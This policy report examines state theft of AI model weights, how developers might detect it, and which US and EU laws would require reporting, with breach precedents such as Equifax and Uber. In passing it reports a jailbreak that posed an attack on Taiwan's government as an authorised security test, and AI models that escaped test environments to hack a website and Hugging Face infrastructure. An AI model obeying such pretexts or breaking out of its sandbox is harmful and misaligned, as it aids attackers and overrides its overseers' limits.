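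If a developer missed the theft, it might still recognise its model later, as has happened with leaks. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user published a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old version.

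Both leaks came to light quickly because the people responsible wanted others to have the weights. Anyone could download the file and examine it, so nobody had to catch an intruder, whereas a government that stole weights would keep its copy private.

Researchers have tried to turn the kind of recognition that exposed Miqu into a reliable test, called fingerprinting. Some tests require the suspect model's weights, while others require only the ability to send it questions and read the answers. Tests that use the weights work well because a copied model's weights still closely resemble the original's. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on testing by questions alone, describes a large gap between the two approaches. Reliably establishing where a model came from is still difficult when the tester has only its answers.

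The tests that rely on questions are improving, however. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to make a model consistently prefer one word over another. Copies and modified versions tend to keep those preferences, which unrelated models tend not to share. In tests on five original models and about 700 suspects, the method did better than earlier techniques. The modified copies it missed had usually become worse models overall, so a thief who modified a model to escape the test would usually have damaged it.

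Another weakness of many earlier tests is that they rely on particular answers, which can change when someone retrains the model or gives it different instructions. *Stemma* (2026) instead compares broader patterns in how models respond, and it separated related from unrelated models more consistently. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to plant an owner's signature in a model's behaviour and recover it later by asking ordinary-looking questions, but the developer has to plant it before the theft.

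A thief would probably start by removing the model's safeguards, but the model may still be identifiable afterward. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal patterns that appear when they refuse harmful requests. Tampering with a model's refusals weakened the match, but its patterns were still closer to the original's than to those of unrelated models. The test requires access to the suspect model's internals, which a foreign government is unlikely to offer.

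All of these methods were designed for a suspect model that somebody can query or inspect. They would be useful if a foreign company launched a chatbot built on stolen weights, or if an American intelligence agency obtained the copy. They are no use when the model runs on a closed government network that only that government's analysts can access, because the developer has nothing to test and may not know that the model exists. If the developer had shared the model with partners, a fingerprint match could show that a copy had escaped its control without showing who had taken it, or when.

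Even if the government used the model for hacking, the victims would struggle to identify the model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into government systems in Taiwan in July 2026, and that the Israeli security firm Dream studied the attack but could not determine which model the agents had used.

### What developers have caught and missed

Public evidence about how well AI developers notice intruders is scarce, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which discloses more than most. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that contractors at some of its data-labelling vendors (firms whose workers rate and write examples for training) had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the contractors had used the key to reach models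 outside their assigned work. This access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The contractors used the models but did not take any weights or get into customer data or the company's core networks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, apparently describing the same incident, reported that the company had seen no sign of it spreading beyond the vendor's system. Anthropic's response was very good, but its detection was poor. The unauthorised users were contractors rather than a foreign intelligence service, and the company still needed an outsider to tell it that they were using one of its best models.

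Anthropic had also gone eleven months without noticing a fault in its own monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology filters and the logging of suspicious conversations on the platforms its contractors used. Around 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

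The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a third case. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet, and in three incidents a model hacked a real website. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old tests after similar trouble at OpenAI. To catch someone exfiltrating its weights, a developer must notice data leaving a supposedly closed system, which Anthropic failed to do during these runs. The machines that hold the weights are presumably monitored more closely than a test environment.

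OpenAI did better with a threat inside its offices. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted.

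OpenAI put a camera in the conference room where a listening device was found, and the camera filmed one of the company's engineers coming in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested the engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

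The engineer pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Wall Street Journal. By late November he was free on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). Prosecutors say he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026) and that a Saudi military official booked flights out of the country for his wife and son. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem. No court has found that he was working for a government.

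Two days is an excellent result, but a recorder behind a television is a physical object that someone can find. If an employee had copied the weights instead, OpenAI would have had to find the evidence in its logs.

### AI in attack and defence

AI is making hackers faster. Lee reports that in the attack on Taiwan's government, up to eight AI agents took four days to map 21 government systems, break into at least 85 accounts and copy more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by telling it that the operation was an authorised security test. Lee also cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing some of the work to AI models.

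Anthropic has seen similar changes among criminals and spies who used its own models. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic could see and stop those users because they were running Claude on its servers, but a stolen copy would run elsewhere.

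AI also helps attackers find the software flaws that let them in. According to SiliconANGLE, Mythos Preview was the first language model that could automatically find severe flaws in large numbers. Even before Mythos Preview appeared, Kutscher estimates, attackers in 2025 began exploiting a flaw on average about a week before its maker released a fix. He did not think AI directly caused that year's breaches, most of which still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. The cases from 2026 suggest that this judgement is already out of date for at least some attackers.

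Defenders can use the same abilities. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws so that software owners can fix them, found 10,000 critical ones in a month. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the hidden recorder was and where it came from.

The most relevant example for weight theft is Anthropic's check of the eleven months of unfiltered conversations. There were about 133 million exchanges, too many for people to read, so the company had one of its models go through everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations. Anthropic set aside those from its own teams and from deliberate safety tests, and its staff read the remaining 62. A developer could search years of network logs for signs of an intruder in much the same way, and repeat the search whenever it received a new tip or had a better model.

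An AI agent may need only minutes to find the weights and the passwords that protect them, but uploading a terabyte at 1 megabit a second still takes 93 days. As the other stages of an attack get faster, the upload becomes the developer's best chance to catch the thief.

It can take that chance only if the logs survive. Anthropic could review the conversations because it had kept the raw transcripts, even though normal logging was off. Skilled intruders delete records of their activity, so Mandiant advises companies to copy logs to a separate central store immediately and to raise an alert whenever a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

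## Whether a discovered theft must be reported

Suppose the logs survive, and a developer finds that someone has copied its best model's weights to a server abroad but taken no conversations, account details or payment data. The FTC can respond only if someone outside the company learns of the theft, so it matters a great deal whether any law requires the company to report it.

In the United States, a privately held developer could usually stay silent about a discovered theft. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes no general federal duty to report AI incidents, only narrower duties that protect personal data, investors or the customers of particular industries. A theft of weights alone falls outside most of these duties.

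### Laws about personal information

All 50 states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. A typical state law covers a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number or bank details. Copying a model's weights does not trigger that duty. If an intruder also copied a file of employees' names and Social Security numbers, the developer would have to notify those employees, but the notice would not have to mention the weights.

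A lawyer could argue that the weights contain personal information, because models memorise fragments of their training data. This argument is weak under state law, since the developer would have to work out whose Social Security numbers were in the model before it could notify anybody. It is stronger in Europe, which defines personal data much more broadly. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a stolen model contained personal data, the developer might have to tell a European privacy regulator within 72 hours.

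Two FTC rules require companies to report breaches directly to the agency. The Safeguards Rule covers financial companies other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. They must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 customers. The Health Breach Notification Rule covers apps and websites that keep health records outside the main medical-privacy law, and gives them up to 60 days to report a breach affecting 500 or more people. An AI developer whose chatbot stores medical records might fall under the health rule, but it would have to report only a breach of those records. Neither rule would require it to report stolen weights.

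### What listed companies must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has a rule that covers weights. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC defines an incident to include unauthorised activity that jeopardises the confidentiality of any information, personal or not, on the company's systems.

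Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Google's parent company and Meta were listed long before. A developer with no publicly traded securities has no such duty.

An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company itself decides whether an incident is material, and must do so "without unreasonable delay". The four days for reporting it run from that decision, not from the theft or its discovery.

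A developer would find it hard to tell investors that losing its best model to a foreign government was unimportant, because they value a leading developer largely for its lead over competitors. The SEC also expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits or government action, as well as immediate costs. The developer could still make a reasonable case that the theft was immaterial. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to sell a rival chatbot, customers would keep paying, and a newer model might replace the stolen one within months. Even a $1 billion loss would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's value. The case would be much easier to make if the stolen model were two years old.

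Anthropic could also disclose a theft that it considered dangerous but immaterial. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty gives the board a reason to disclose a theft even if the share price would suffer, but it sets no deadline and does not require the board to disclose any particular theft.

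The US attorney general can delay a disclosure by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the attorney general can add up to another 60, for a total of 120 days. The SEC can allow a longer delay by separate order. The Justice Department gives the example of an attack through a flaw that has no known fix, where an announcement could invite more attacks. A state theft that used such a flaw, known as a zero-day, would fit well.

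Once the delay ends, the company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effects. It need not name the thief or give technical details that would hamper its response. The filing is public, so reporters, Congress and FTC staff could read it. Of the US duties now in force, this one is the most likely to bring a theft of weights alone to the FTC's attention.

### California and New York require an injury

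California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Copying a model's weights without permission counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

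Suppose a developer discovers in March 2027 that a foreign government has its weights. It does not have to report the theft to California. In 2028 that government uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has now resulted in a death, and the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers that it has. But if investigators cannot identify the model, as happened after the attack on Taiwan's government, the developer might never learn that the theft had become reportable.

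SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights does not become a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, so the deadline does not cover a dangerous theft before then.

Another item on the list is harm from a "catastrophic risk". This requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law counts intangible property, and a leading model's weights may well be worth over $1 billion. If autonomous AI agents had copied them, a determined state lawyer might argue that the theft itself met the definition. The developer would reply, probably successfully, that it still has its weights and so has lost no property,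 and that the law does not count a fall in the company's share value.

The injury condition was added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the July 2025 version of the bill listed any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying or modification of them, without mentioning harm. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* reports that later amendments added the words "death or bodily injury". San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators made many last-minute changes that September, some of which also narrowed what whistleblowers could safely report.

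The legislature had reason to narrow the July wording, which, read literally, would have required a report whenever an employee opened the wrong folder of weights. It could have fixed that by dropping mere access from the list, or by requiring evidence that someone outside the company had obtained a copy. Instead, it removed the reporting requirement for nearly every theft that a regulator would want to hear about early.

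SB 53 does give California another way to hold a large developer to a promise about thefts. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If it promised in that framework to tell the authorities about any theft of weights, it would break the law by not reporting one. A large developer that breaks its framework, or fails to report an incident, can owe up to $1 million per violation. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

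Under New York's RAISE Act, the theft of a model's weights counts as a safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, as in California. An early text of the bill from the New York State Senate counted a theft if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A theft by a hostile government would have had a good chance of meeting that test. Lawmakers replaced that definition through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

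New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Penalties for a large developer can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

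Even if a theft must be reported, the report might not go beyond state officials. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Both states may share reports with federal authorities but don't have to, and California officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help the other states but would not by itself involve the FTC.

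### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A stolen model that is stored unused on a foreign government's servers has not obviously led to any of these.

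The code of practice that accompanies the act is much more specific, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer that does not yet have all the facts can record what is missing and send the rest later. This makes the deadline more realistic, since a forensic investigation may take months.

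The code is voluntary, however, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the act (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. After a theft, a company that had not signed could argue that only the act's own definition applied. The act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is also debatable whether they cover models that developers keep for themselves, whose weights a foreign government may want most.

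OpenAI has already reported one incident to the AI Office. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report that incident but that the act may not cover similar ones in future. OpenAI's models damaged another company's systems in that case, whereas the only immediate victim of a quiet theft of weights might be the developer itself.

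The AI Office must keep such reports confidential and has no duty to pass them to the FTC, so an American developer could report a theft to the AI Office within five days without the FTC learning of it.

### The unfinished federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could eventually cover most large AI developers. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would apply to most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would count a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident. A theft of weights would probably qualify, even if no one had been hurt.

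Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect. In September 2025, CISA moved its target date for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Merken and Scarcella do not mention CIRCIA in their September 2026 list of duties.

Even a final rule would not give the FTC an easy case. CIRCIA exempts the reports from public-records requests and generally bars agencies from taking enforcement action against a company using information obtained solely through its report. If CISA told the FTC about a theft, FTC staff would need to get the evidence from another source. Congress had a good reason for this protection, because companies are more willing to ask for help quickly if their reports cannot be used against them. But it also means the government might know about a theft while the FTC could do little with that knowledge.

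### Anthropic's proposal and the federal bills

Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Large developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights to a designated government agency, even if it caused no death, injury or other harm. They would have 15 days from discovering the theft or learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The agency would share the report with relevant federal agencies and national laboratories, and the report would be exempt from public-records laws. The agency could also seek civil penalties, scaled to a company's global revenue, for failure to report.

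This would close the main gap in the California and New York laws. The proposal is notable because Anthropic's own weights could be stolen, although the rule would also bind its competitors and keep thefts from any of these companies out of the news. The fifteen-day reporting deadline is five times as long as New York's. In that time, an intruder could finish copying a second model. If the government had heard about the theft sooner, it might have seized the server holding the first one.

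Anthropic's wording also leaves out unauthorised access. Suppose an intruder reached the machine holding the weights eight months ago, and the network logs from that time have expired. The developer can prove that the intruder got in but not that any weights were taken. It would have to report only if those facts supported a "reasonable belief" that someone had copied the weights, and its lawyers might well conclude that they did not. It would be safer to require a report whenever an outsider reached the weights, unless the developer could show that no copy had left. That rule would also reward companies that kept their logs.

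Congress has focused more on how models behave. Merken and Scarcella describe an unenacted bill that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. That would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but a model can be stolen without misbehaving. Another proposal, also not law, would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions.

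For a theft of weights alone, the current duties and Anthropic's proposal compare as follows:

| Duty | Must the developer report it? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would the FTC learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach-notification laws | No, personal information only | Varies | Affected people, sometimes a regulator | No |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | No, financial customers' information only | 30 days | FTC | No |
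| FTC Health Breach Notification Rule | No, health records only | 60 days | Affected people and the FTC | No |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Yes, if the company is listed and the theft is material | Four business days after deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general grants a delay | The public | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Only if death or injury results | 15 days | State emergency office, in confidence | Only if the state shares it |
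| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if death or injury results | 72 hours | State financial regulator, in confidence | Only if the state shares it |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful unless serious harm follows | Without undue delay | AI Office and national authorities, in confidence | Not normally |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer has signed | Five days | AI Office and national authorities, in confidence | Not normally |
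| CIRCIA | Probably, once a final rule takes effect | 72 hours | CISA, in confidence | Possibly, but with limits on using it |
| Anthropic's proposal, not law | Yes | 15 days | A designated agency, in confidence | Only if the agency shares it |

### OpenAI kept a breach to itself

OpenAI has faced a milder version of this decision. In early 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz of the New York Times reported the breach in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024), citing two people familiar with the incident.

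OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security, and they did not tell the FBI. The public learned about it from Metz's article on 4 July 2024.

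Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, afterwards sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and he said the dismissal was politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns were the reason and disputed his description of its security.

OpenAI's executives may have been right about the hacker, but they made the judgement alone, and nobody with access to intelligence on foreign hackers could correct them. If the same thing happened today, the California and New York laws would not require a report, because the hacker took no weights and injured nobody. By July 2023 the FTC was investigating OpenAI, partly over a bug that had exposed some users' payment details that March. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the agency about the forum breach.

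### Uber hid a breach during an FTC investigation

Staying silent about a theft is riskier when the FTC is already investigating the company, as the case of Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, shows. The FTC was investigating a 2014 breach at Uber and had demanded information about any other unauthorised access to users' personal data. Sullivan testified under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data. They had copied records on about 57 million riders and drivers.

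Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty, a programme for rewarding researchers who report security flaws. Uber had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In August 2017 the FTC announced a proposed settlement over the 2014 breach, still unaware of the 2016 breach. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed that breach in November.

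The FTC withdrew the proposed settlement and negotiated a stricter one, which it made final in October 2018. The new settlement required Uber to give the agency all of its outside security assessments and to report certain future breaches of consumer information. Uber paid the FTC no fine because it was not yet under an order when it hid the breach, but it paid $148 million to settle with the states, whose breach-notification laws it had broken.

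In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

If the hackers had taken only model weights, the states could not have used their breach-notification laws. The FTC's demand to Uber concerned personal information, so an honest answer need not have mentioned weights. A company that nobody is investigating also has no proceeding to obstruct. The misprision charge could still apply, because hacking into a company and stealing its trade secrets are federal crimes even when no personal information is taken. But silence alone is not misprision, and Sullivan's jury had evidence of active steps such as the false agreements. A developer's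 executives could learn of a theft, fix the flaw and tell no one without committing that crime.

Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, could disclose the breach because several people at the company knew about it and there were records he could find. A quiet state theft might leave far fewer records.

### When the warning is classified

An American agency that finds stolen weights on a foreign server may warn the developer's employees who hold security clearances. Those employees may not repeat classified details to anyone without a clearance, including colleagues and most FTC lawyers, and doing so can be a crime. The agency may instead give the developer a few unclassified details, such as an internet address and a date, without explaining how it knows.

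The developer can then search its logs for that address. Whatever it finds belongs to the developer and is not classified just because a secret tip led to it, so the developer can report it or give it to the FTC. Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle when the logs have expired or the intruder has deleted them, because the only proof that anyone took the weights may then be the government's own intelligence.

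Even if the intelligence agency told the FTC about the theft, the FTC would have trouble using the evidence. The FTC publishes its complaints, and a company that contests one can challenge the evidence at a hearing. A 1980 law sets special procedures for classified evidence in federal criminal courts, but it does not cover FTC hearings. The FTC would have to build its case from the company's records or persuade the intelligence agency to declassify something. The intelligence agency would have good reason to refuse if it was still watching the thieves.

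### Why investigators write less down

A developer that discovers a theft will probably call a lawyer first. The lawyer then hires the forensic investigators, so that their work counts as part of preparing legal advice or a defence against lawsuits. Legal privilege can then allow the company to withhold the investigators' communications and reports from regulators and opponents in court.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods conducted more than 60 interviews with people who work on breaches and cyber insurance. They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who at the company could see the findings. Some discouraged written reports altogether. A company could therefore pay for an expert investigation without its own engineers ever reading a full account of what went wrong.

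Lawyers became more cautious after several courts ordered companies to hand over forensic reports. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One give customers who were suing the bank Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. That decision gives lawyers a reason to prefer hearing findings by phone to receiving them in writing.

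This advice is often good for the client in the short run, because a frank report that lists every ignored warning would be the most useful exhibit a plaintiff or the FTC could have. But following it harms the company's future security and makes any later investigation harder. The harm is especially serious for weight theft, because there are no cardholders or students whose own records could help reconstruct what happened.

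The new state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). A developer could file its report on time and still have no written findings about how the thief got in.

Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the FTC can demand the original logs and question the engineers under oath. But an FTC case can take years, as Illuminate's did, and by then an engineer who was briefed only in person might remember little of what was said.

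## What regulators did after earlier state intrusions

Five intrusions by foreign governments into large American companies have a detailed public record: Equifax, Starwood (now part of Marriott), Yahoo, SolarWinds and Microsoft. The FTC brought cases over Equifax and Starwood, and in both the intruders had taken huge amounts of personal information.

### Equifax: the settlement came before the indictment

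Equifax is one of the three main American credit-reporting companies. In March 2017 the US government warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. Two days later, someone scanning Equifax's systems found the flaw on a site where people dispute errors in their credit reports. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), Equifax had circulated the warning internally, but because its mailing list was out of date, the warning never reached the people who should have fixed the site.

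On 13 May, intruders used the flaw to start copying data. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, used them to reach 48 more databases, ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small encrypted batches. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but a digital certificate it relied on had expired about ten months before the breach, so the traffic passed through uninspected. On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate and soon noticed strange commands, by which time the theft had gone on for about 76 days.

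The intruders had left the logs intact, so Equifax could work out what they had taken. It told the public about the breach on 7 September, and the FTC opened an investigation that month. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the states. Of that, $300 million went to a fund for consumers, $175 million to the states and $100 million to the CFPB as a civil penalty. The FTC accused Equifax of failing to install the fix, storing passwords in plain text and not separating its databases. It called the intruders "hackers" and did not link them to any government.

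On 10 February 2020, seven months after the FTC settlement, US Attorney General William Barr announced that a grand jury had indicted four members of the Chinese military for the theft, following a two-year investigation (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*). China denied involvement, according to DW's *US charges 4 Chinese military 'hackers'* (2020). The FTC had not needed to know who the thieves were, and waiting to find out would only have delayed the settlement.

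Barr said the officers had also stolen Equifax's trade secrets, including its database designs. The FTC's settlement announcement covers only the consumer data. If the officers had taken only the designs, as a spy might take only a model's weights, the FTC would have had little reason to investigate.

According to GAO, the FTC acted only after the Equifax breach because it has no power to examine credit-reporting companies for compliance with the FTC Act, so it "typically must rely on its enforcement authority after an incident has occurred". Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable" in a report released with the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They suggested that the FTC might need more oversight powers, and Democrats also wanted to strengthen the agency, according to Fortune's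 *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018).

### Starwood: four years undetected, six more to an order

Intruders broke into the hotel group Starwood's reservation system around July 2014. They still had access when Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, and kept it until September 2018, when a monitoring tool flagged a database query from an administrator's account that the administrator had not made. By then they had accessed 339 million guest records, including 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers, according to the FTC.

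Marriott knew in September that it had an intruder, but it had no proof of theft for another two months. In November its investigators found and decrypted two deleted files that contained guest data. Marriott's chief executive, Arne Sorenson, later told senators that investigators had found no evidence of access to guest data until then. Marriott announced the breach on 30 November.

Officials quickly blamed China for the Marriott breach but never proved the accusation in court. Within two weeks of Marriott's announcement, anonymous sources blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, but cautioned that the investigation was unfinished (NPR, *Chinese Hackers Are Likely Responsible For Marriott Data Breach, Reports Say*). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly blamed China on 12 December (The Washington Times, 2018). Three months later, Sorenson was still unsure whether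 China was responsible (*Marriott CEO apologizes for data breach, unsure if China responsible*, a Reuters story reposted by Dissent, 2019). Barr repeated the accusation in his Equifax speech, but prosecutors have announced no charges over Marriott. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Marriott International* lists the attackers as "suspected" Chinese operatives.

The FTC announced its case in October 2024 and again named no government. It alleged weak password and firewall controls, outdated software and inadequate monitoring. The case also covered two other breaches. One of them, in Marriott's own network, began in September 2018, the same month Marriott caught the Starwood intruder, but Marriott did not notice it until February 2020.

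Marriott paid $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia but nothing to the FTC, because the agency had no authority to seek civil penalties. The FTC's order became final on 20 December 2024 and imposes obligations for 20 years (Liebermann, Pastore and colleagues, 2025, *FTC’s Consent Order Against Marriott*). By then, more than ten years had passed since the intruders entered and six since the public learned of them. Britain's privacy regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million four years earlier, so the time needed for such an investigation does not fully explain the FTC's delay.

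### Yahoo: the company knew within days

According to the SEC's *Altaba, Formerly Known as Yahoo!, Charged* (2018), Yahoo's security team learned within days of a December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels", the usernames, email addresses and other details of hundreds of millions of users. Yahoo left the theft out of its public filings for nearly two years, according to NYU Law. It disclosed the theft publicly in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon.

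In that announcement, Yahoo blamed a state-sponsored attacker but did not name the state. On 15 March 2017 the Justice Department charged four people over the theft, which affected more than 500 million accounts (Hackett 2017, *Yahoo Hack*). Two were officers of Russia's FSB security service, and prosecutors dated the conspiracy to January 2014 (Justice Department, *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*). The hackers may therefore have been inside Yahoo's network for most of a year before they took the main database.

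In April 2018 Yahoo's successor company, Altaba, paid the SEC $35 million for misleading investors by concealing the theft, rather than for poor security. The FTC announced no case. Verizon had cut the price it paid for Yahoo's business by $350 million, ten times the SEC penalty, after learning of this breach and an earlier one.

Yahoo kept quiet about its breach even though state notification laws cover the personal information it lost and its own staff knew who had probably taken it. A developer that lost only weights would have even less reason to disclose the theft.

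### SolarWinds: a customer found the intruder

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to the SEC, Russian hackers first reached its network in January 2019. They inserted a backdoor into an update for its Orion product. SolarWinds began sending the update to customers in March 2020, and up to 18,000 of them installed it. The hackers then chose a much smaller number to spy on, including about nine US government agencies and 100 companies.

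SolarWinds did not notice the intrusion. In late 2020 an employee of FireEye, a security firm that used Orion, received an alert that someone had registered a new phone to a colleague's account, which the colleague had not done. FireEye traced the intruder back to the Orion update and warned the public on 13 December, nearly two years after the hackers first reached SolarWinds. The US Justice Department had seen odd traffic from its Orion server in May 2020 and asked SolarWinds about it, but investigators missed the cause. FireEye's discovery was partly luck, since the hackers had chosen to steal from one of the world's best firms at detecting intrusions.

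The US government said in January 2021 that the SolarWinds attackers were probably Russian. In April it named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and imposed sanctions. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that the company had publicly described its security as better than its own engineers knew it to be. One engineer had warned in 2018 that the company's remote-access system was "not very secure".

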